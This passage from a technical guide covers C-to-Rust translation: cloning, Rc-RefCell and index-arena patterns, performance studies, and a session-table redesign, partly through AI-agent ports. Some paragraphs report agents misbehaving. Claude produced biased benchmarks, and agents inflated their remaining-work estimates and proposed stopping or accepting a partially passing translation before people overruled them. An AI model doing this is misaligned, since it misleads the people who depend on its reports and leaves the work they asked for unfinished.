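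If the rules never change, sessions can share them through an `Rc<Vec<u8>>` without a `RefCell`. Each session then holds only an 8-byte handle, the same size as the pointer in C.

If a program clones 1 MB of rules for each request and drops the copy when the request ends, it copies 10 GB over 10,000 requests. Peak memory rises by only about 1 MB if the program handles one request at a time. Measuring peak memory can therefore help find clones that the program keeps, but finding short-lived ones requires a profile or a count of the bytes allocated over the whole run.

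Cloning can also make the amount of data copied grow faster than the input. If every request clones the whole session table, and each user makes one request, doubling the number of users doubles both the number of clones and the size of each, so the program copies four times as much. With 1,000 users it copies 32 MB of records in total, which nobody would notice, but with 100,000 users it copies 320 GB.

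The best evidence of needless copying in practice comes from Henriksson's bioinformatics translations, 35 of which reached a usable state. The agents tended to copy memory unnecessarily in their first pass. According to the guide, cloning is the number one reason a Rust translation might be slower than its original, and checking resident memory can help diagnose it. The usual fixes were to take or return a reference instead of a copy, or to add results to an existing buffer.

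This advice comes from experience, without figures for how many clones the agents wrote or how much time the clones took. Many of the originals were in C++, Java, Python or R, not C. AI agents also chose the benchmarks, and Claude often produced biased ones, so Henriksson used OpenAI's Codex for the final measurements. High memory use can also have other causes. For example, both agents sometimes added code that deliberately "forgets" memory, which leaks it. Several translations still used more memory than their originals, and Henriksson expects that fixing them would take larger design changes, raw pointers or more complex buffer handling.

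The second reason in the guide is missing logic. A translation can omit a shortcut that made the original fast and still pass its tests, and the resulting slowdown can be far larger than any that copying causes. The `retain` line is an example, since the session program would still be slow with 100,000 sessions even if every clone were removed.

Small clones are fast, and their speed can depend on details that have little to do with their size. Crane and Sen learned from a user that Rust generates different, usually faster, machine code for `clone` if the type also has the `Copy` trait. They decided against adding the trait to their large types because that would allow accidental copies.

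### Slow translations without any of the patterns

A translation can be much slower than C even if it contains no clones, Rc-RefCell or index arenas. Yuan and colleagues measured C2Rust's output, which uses raw pointers, on 19 operations from eight C projects. The operations ranged from 0.6% faster than C to 62.2% slower. Twelve were more than 3% slower, and eight of those were more than 25% slower.

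Comparing the compiled C and Rust code revealed nine recurring causes of performance differences. One is leftover bounds checks, which occur because C2Rust turns some fixed-size C arrays into Rust arrays. Another is that Rust clamps a floating-point number to the integer type's range when converting it, even where the number can't be out of range. The compiler also failed to inline some functions and vectorize some code in Rust, though it did both in C. None of the nine causes is cloning or reference counting.

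These problems can also be fixed without changing ownership. Yuan and colleagues built a tool that has a language model rewrite slow functions according to rules for the nine causes. The tool keeps a rewrite only if the output stays the same and the program gets faster. It sped up 40 of 41 operations from twelve other projects, and 18 of those 40 ended up faster than C.

The video decoder started from C2Rust output as well. That version was 3.8% slower than C. When Crane and Sen removed the bounds checks with a modified compiler, it was still 3% slower. The slowdown reached about 11% as they replaced the unsafe code with safe types, and optimisation then brought it below 6%. Part of the slowdown came from filling large buffers with zeros, which C had left uninitialised. The code that handles panics also made some functions harder to optimise, even though it never ran. About half of the decoder's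 running time is spent in hand-written assembly that both versions share, so the slowdown in the Rust part is probably about twice the overall figure.

Here are the whole-program results next to each other:

| Translation | Running time compared with C | How the Rust reaches shared data |
|---|---|---|
| C2Rust output, 19 operations | 0.6% less to 62% more | Raw pointers |
| Video decoder, C2Rust output | 3.8% more | Raw pointers |
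| Video decoder, after the rewrite | Under 6% more | Mostly safe types, with locks and atomics |
| PHP interpreter | 11% to 17% more | Safe Rust, with a generational arena for PHP references |
| Six other interpreters | 16% to 162% more | Safe Rust, with Rc-RefCell in mujs |

The PHP rewrite by Li and colleagues was about 17% slower than the C engine on a long benchmark and 11% slower on the functionality tests. String operations were 18% slower, which they attribute to how their engine manages memory. They see no fundamental reason why safe Rust couldn't use the same technique as C there. Compiling large PHP scripts took nearly twice as long. The published figures don't separate the overhead of the generational arena from the rest.

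Wang and colleagues timed each of their six interpreters on its test suite. In total, the Rust versions took between 1.16 and 2.62 times as long as the C versions. In five of the six, the median test took 1.28 to 1.51 times as long. Each measurement includes program startup, which can hide a slowdown in very short tests. Wang and colleagues did not try to optimise the Rust code, and they did not report memory use. Memory measurements would be especially useful for mujs, because its translation can leak reference cycles.

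### Deciding which slowdowns to blame on the patterns

Of these measurements, only the skip list isolates one of the three patterns in a structure with many pointers to the same data. On that evidence, Rc-RefCell can account for a slowdown of 10% to 20% in code that mostly follows links from node to node. A program that takes twice as long as the C version needs another explanation, unless a profile shows that it does little besides counting references.

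Indices can cause larger slowdowns, mainly in tight loops over an array, where a bounds check can block another optimisation. Cloning a large value inside a loop can slow a program by any factor, depending on how much it copies. The evidence for this is the arithmetic and Henriksson's experience, because no one has published a measurement of how much time translated C programs spend on clones.

C2Rust can help separate the effects of the patterns from the general effects of moving to Rust. The tester translates the same C program with C2Rust, then times the C original, the C2Rust version and the safe translation. Suppose the C2Rust version takes 1.30 times as long as C, and the safe translation takes 1.45 times as long. The safe version is then about 12% slower than the C2Rust version, which uses raw pointers (1.45 / 1.30), and only that 12% could be due to the patterns. The estimate is rough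 because the safe version may have avoided some of C2Rust's own inefficiencies. The method also requires a working C2Rust translation, and for picoc, one of the six interpreters, C2Rust's output failed all 154 tests.

In the session table, the `retain` line is likely to cost more than any of the patterns. At one nanosecond per name, a logout with 100,000 sessions takes 100 µs. That is almost 300 times the extra time that Rc-RefCell added to an insertion in the skip list. Searching from the newest session and stopping at the first match would bring the cost back to C's level if Ann was the last to log in:

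```rust
if let Some(i) = sessions.iter().rposition(|s| s.user == "ann") {
    sessions.remove(i);
}
```

This works for the clone version and, with a `borrow()`, for the Rc-RefCell version. It doesn't suit an index arena because `remove` shifts the later records.

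## Deciding whether to accept, repair or redesign

A reviewer who finds a clone, an Rc-RefCell or an index in a translation can accept it, repair it in place, or redesign the data around it. The reviewer can choose better by first working out what design the data needs and then comparing that with the translation, because the same Rust type can suit some data and not others. For example, a clone is right for an audit log but wrong for a login session.

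### Four questions about the data

The decision depends first on whether each object has one natural owner. The pointer inventory already lists the owners. If other functions use the object only during a call, owned values and plain references are enough. If the objects point to each other in cycles and none is a natural owner, an array can own them all.

The choice also depends on whether the objects can all be freed together. The nodes of a syntax tree all become useless when the program finishes compiling the file, so an arena with plain indices, freed as a whole, suits them. That design suits sessions less well because they end one at a time.

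The third question is whether the program modifies an object while other parts of the code hold references to it. If it doesn't, those parts can share the object without a RefCell. If it does, a clone will go out of date, and Rc handles need run-time borrow checks. With an array and indices, the code that modifies the object borrows the array briefly, and the compiler checks the borrow.

The last question is what a holder should get after the program deletes the object. It might need the old values, the object itself until it has finished, or a clear sign that the object is gone. The C code often doesn't answer this because its behaviour at that point is undefined, so someone who knows what the program is for has to decide.

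| What the data needs | Design |
|---|---|
| One owner, and others use the object only during a call | Owned values and references |
| All objects end together | Arena freed as a whole, with plain indices |
| The holder needs the values as they were | Clone |
| The object should last until its last holder has finished | Rc, with a Cell or RefCell only if someone writes |
| Objects end singly, holders must notice, and an array can own them | Generational index |
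| Objects end singly, holders must notice, and the code already uses Rc | Weak |

The last two rows give a holder the same information. A generational index needs the table at every lookup, so functions take an extra parameter. A Weak handle works without the table, but writes still go through run-time borrow checks.

In the session table, the list owns the records, records end one at a time, and `demote` writes to a record while `current` refers to it. If a request should detect that its session has ended, `current` should be a generational index or a `Weak`. If the request should be allowed to finish before the record is freed, the existing `Rc` is correct.

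### Local repairs and redesigns

A local repair leaves the owner alone and changes how one holder reaches the object.

| Repair | What changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rc to Weak | The field's type and every access through it | No other strong handle exists, so the object disappears too early |
| Bare index to generational index | The arena's methods and the type of every stored index | Some code treats a failed lookup as permission |
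| Shorter borrow | A few lines in one function | The object changes or disappears between two borrows |

Shortening the borrow looks the most harmless. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes a guide written for moving the JavaScript runtime Bun to Rust from Zig, another language with manual memory management. The guide recommends that when two mutable borrows overlap, the translator copy the number needed, such as a length or an index, into a local variable, end the borrow, and then borrow again. This is usually fine, but if other code removes an element before the copied index is used, the index can be stale.

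A redesign changes what owns the object or which functions may remove it. To estimate the work, the reviewer can change the type of the field that holds the object, run `cargo check`, and count the functions and files with errors. This count is a lower bound, because the compiler reports borrow errors only after the types are correct. For scale, Fallin's change to the processor simulator affected about one line in 30.

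An agent's estimates of its own remaining work need checking. When Wang and colleagues translated the wren interpreter, an agent with 484 of 526 tests passing estimated that the rest would take another 10 to 17 days and asked whether to stop. A person told it to continue and later had it restarted with instructions to restructure the code. The entire translation took 46 hours. On pocketpy, an agent proposed accepting a translation that passed 35 of 44 tests because the other nine would need changes to the parser and lexer. It also had to continue, and the finished translation passes all the provided tests.

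The main risk of a redesign is that the new code compiles and each function works alone, but the program fails as a whole. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* describes an example from iodine, which tunnels internet traffic through DNS queries. Its developer put locks around three of the client's global variables at once. The code compiled and the tunnel connected, but transfers stalled at zero bytes. Adding the locks one at a time, with a full run after each, exposed two deadlocks that the compiler can't detect.

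### A session table that clears `current`

The C code keeps `current` and the table as separate globals. The redesign puts them in one struct so that `logout` can access both. It uses the generational `Table` from the section on index arenas, and `SessionId` now also derives `PartialEq`.

```rust
struct Server { table: Table, current: Option<SessionId> }

impl Server {
    fn login(&mut self, user: &str, is_admin: bool) -> SessionId {
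        self.table.login(user, is_admin)
    }
    fn serve(&mut self, id: SessionId) {
        self.current = Some(id);
    }
    fn logout(&mut self, id: SessionId) {
        self.table.logout(id);
        if self.current == Some(id) { self.current = None; }
    }
    fn current(&self) -> Option<&Session> {
        self.table.get(self.current?)
    }
}
```

Here is the usual run:

```rust
let mut server = Server {
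    table: Table { slots: vec![], free: vec![] },
    current: None,
};
let ann = server.login("ann", false);
server.serve(ann);
server.logout(ann);
server.login("bo", true);
match server.current() {
    None => println!("session ended"),
    Some(s) if s.is_admin => println!("admin page"),
    Some(_) => println!("refused"),
}
```

The program prints "session ended". The second column below shows this run for each version, and the third shows what happens if someone demotes Bo while the program is serving him.

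| Version | Ann's request after Bo's login | Bo's request after his demotion |
|---|---|---|
| C | Almost certainly the admin page | Refused |
| Clone | Refused, but Ann's ended session continues | Admin page |
| Rc-RefCell | Refused, but Ann's ended session continues | Refused |
| Plain index | Admin page | Refused |
| Redesign | "Session ended" | Refused |

Checking the generation is still useful after `logout` clears `current`, because the check also catches copies of Ann's id that `logout` can't reach. In a server that handles many requests at once, each request would hold its own id, replacing the single `current` field.

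The borrow checker also catches stale references again. If the program keeps the result of `server.current()`, logs Ann out and then reads the record, it fails to compile with E0502, the error that the three original versions were written to avoid. The programmer can fix this by calling `current()` again after the logout, when it returns `None`.

The redesign also changes the interface of `logout`. In C, `logout("ann")` removes the newest session with that name, which may be the wrong one if Ann has logged in on two devices. The new `logout` takes an id, so callers that know only a name have to find the session first.

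The program didn't need the redesign for this one run, because replacing the `Rc` handle in `current` with a `Weak` also produces "session ended" with far fewer changes. The redesign becomes worthwhile when other things have to end with a session, such as open files or a half-finished payment, because `logout` is then the only place that handles them.

### The regular-expression parser in mujs

Reboot, a system by Wang and colleagues, made a larger redesign when it translated the regular-expression compiler of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter. The C functions share a struct, `cstate`, which holds the parser's own data, a pointer to the output program, the two ends of an arena for the parse tree's nodes, and the data for `setjmp` and `longjmp`.

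The output program and the arena are in the shared struct because of those last fields. When the parser finds a syntax error, `longjmp` goes straight back to the function that started the compilation, skipping any cleanup in the functions in between. The error handler must therefore be able to reach everything that needs freeing.

The Rust version returns errors as ordinary `Result` values instead. Simplified, and with invented names, it works like this:

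```rust
fn compile(pattern: &str) -> Result<Program, String> {
    let mut state = CompileState::new(pattern);
    let tree: Box<Node> = parse(&mut state)?;   // an error returns here
    let mut program = Program::new();
    emit(&mut program, &tree);
    Ok(program)
}
```

When a function fails, it returns to its caller, and Rust drops whatever the function owned. The output program can therefore be a local variable, and each node can have its own `Box`. The error handler has nothing to free, so the struct no longer has fields for the arena, the output program and `longjmp`. The change affected the signature of every function that uses the struct.

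The C arena was a good design by the four questions. Each node has one parent, all the nodes' lifetimes end together, and no code uses them afterwards. An index arena would have passed review as well as the owned tree does. The redesign removed the manual cleanup.

It also has a weakness with deeply nested patterns. The C version of this parser contained CVE-2019-12798, one of the 20 old vulnerabilities in Wang and colleagues' security test. It sized its node buffer at twice the pattern's length, the calculation overflowed, and the parser wrote past the end of the buffer. The Rust code from that test doesn't need that buffer, so the overflow is gone, but a deeply nested pattern now exhausts the stack as the program walks the tree. A limit on nesting depth would turn this into an ordinary error.

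Reboot could restructure the parser because it translates one program feature at a time. The C version without regular expressions was a complete interpreter, and so was its Rust translation. The next step added all the regular expression support, including about 1,500 lines in the new `regexp.rs` and 400 in the file for string functions. Nothing outside this feature depended on `cstate`, so no function had to keep its C signature. Without human help, the agent passed 122 of 168 tests on its first attempt and all of them on its fifth.

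A translator that works function by function has less room to change types, because the untranslated functions still use the old ones. In iodine, the Rust encoding functions at first needed wrappers that accepted raw pointers, because their callers still passed C-style function tables. A later change replaced four duplicated tables and eight wrappers with a single Rust enum.

It is unknown how much the freedom to restructure contributed to Reboot's results. Wang and colleagues compared Reboot with a version that has just as much freedom but translates the whole program in one step. For mujs, the one-step version passed 65.6% of the unseen tests, compared with Reboot's 74.8%, and 35.9% of the conformance tests, compared with 83.9%. Small, tested steps evidently matter a lot, although each figure comes from one run. A comparison with function-by-function translation by the same agents would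 measure the effect of the freedom to restructure.

### Keeping the source design at first

*Item 15* warns programmers that the borrow rules will change how they design data structures, which suggests redesigning during the translation. The argument for redesigning later is that if the translation keeps the original design, the translator can compare the two programs step by step and treat every difference as a fault. If the translator also redesigns the program, some differences are intended, and someone has to separate them from the mistakes.

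*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a port that took this approach. Ladybird is a new web browser written mainly in C++. Its founder, Kling, used AI coding agents to translate the front end of its JavaScript engine, the part that turns scripts into bytecode. The Rust version had to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ version, so it even copies how the C++ code allocates registers. The port took about two weeks, came to about 25,000 lines, and caused no regressions in 52,898 conformance tests and 12,461 of the project's own tests.

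Kling also ran both versions on every script while browsing the web and compared their output. Ladybird (2026) added a setting that let everyone do this, and another that switched back to C++. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, a comment on Kling's post, Willison (2026) argues that comparing output with a trusted implementation makes work with coding agents much safer.

Kling calls the translated Rust unidiomatic and postponed the cleanup until the team could remove the C++ version. The next month, the team deleted about 20,000 lines of C++ and removed compatibility code from the Rust (Ladybird, 2026). It also made the syntax tree's nodes smaller, which cut memory use by 15% when parsing large scripts.

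In the same month, Ladybird replaced its regular-expression engine with a newly designed one in Rust, which ran one benchmark about six times faster. Unlike the old engine, the new one builds a syntax tree before it generates bytecode, so checking that the two engines produced the same bytecode was no longer a useful test. The team instead imported the regular-expression tests of two other browser engines.

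The faithful approach works well for a compiler front end, which turns text into bytecode and has a specification that defines the correct output. It is a poor fit for the session table because the most faithful of the three original translations gives Ann the admin page. Runs where the C program has undefined behaviour therefore need their own expected results from the start.

### What to record for the second stage

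Postponed work is easy to forget. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, deliberately keeping the old structure. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model the agents used.) The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a constant with the placeholder value 64 and a comment that it would do until "Phase B". The original value was up to 2,048. The placeholder reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit.

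The translation of iodine included a second stage, but it did not redesign the data structures. The whole translation took 37 developer-hours, and all 37 mutable globals became atomics or were put behind locks. The server still reaches its table of users through raw pointer offsets into an array that C code allocated. The paper leaves redesigning shared state to future work because that requires reasoning about the whole program.

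Before the first stage ends, the team should therefore record what the second will need. Bun's team had agents propose a lifetime for the struct fields in the old code, had two more review each proposal, and stored the results in a file for the translating agents. That file does much the same job as the pointer inventory. The porting guide also required a "PORT NOTE" comment wherever the translator had rearranged code for the borrow checker. For the session table, such a note could look like this:

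```rust
// PORT NOTE: in C, a pointer into the session list.
// logout() frees the record but leaves this pointer set.
// Now a plain index, so it can reach another user's session.
// Decided: after logout, a request gets "session ended".
// Fix before: deleting the C version. Responsible: login team.
current: usize,
```

The note should come with a test that fails today, marked `#[ignore = "second stage"]` so that it doesn't block other work. Running `cargo test -- --ignored` shows which of these problems remain. Each placeholder needs the original value next to it and a test that exceeds the placeholder value.

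The team also needs a date or event that starts the second stage, as the removal of the C++ code did for Ladybird. Before deleting the old program, the team should save its outputs or keep a working build to compare with the redesign.

### A review form

The reviewer fills in one row for each kind of pattern in the translation. A pattern that meets its condition can stay. One that fails needs a redesign if the wrong part of the program owns the object, and a local repair otherwise. The right-hand columns combine the findings for all versions of the session table, including the `demote` function.

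| Check | Pass condition | Session table | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every long-lived C pointer has a known owner and a written answer for what its holder sees after deletion | Three pointers; holders of `current` should see "session ended" | Pass |
| Clone | Neither copy changes while both are in use, or the program needs the old values | A demotion doesn't reach `current` | Repair: look the session up by id |
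| Rc | The object should last until its last holder has finished, and no strong handles form a cycle | `current` keeps a session alive after logout | Repair: use Weak |
| RefCell | Someone writes while others hold a handle, no guard stays alive during calls to other code, and the re-entry tests pass | In a record, only `is_admin` changes | Repair: use `Cell<bool>` |
| Plain index | The program never removes, moves or replaces an object while an index to it remains | Bo gets Ann's slot | Repair: add a generation |
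| Weak or generational index | Every failed lookup leads to a refusal or an error, and the test that deletes, reinserts and looks again passes | Ann's request gets "session ended" | Accept |
| Ownership | One part of the program controls everything that must end with the object | `logout` and `current` are separate in the first three versions | Redesign with `Server` if more state depends on the session; otherwise the repairs are enough |
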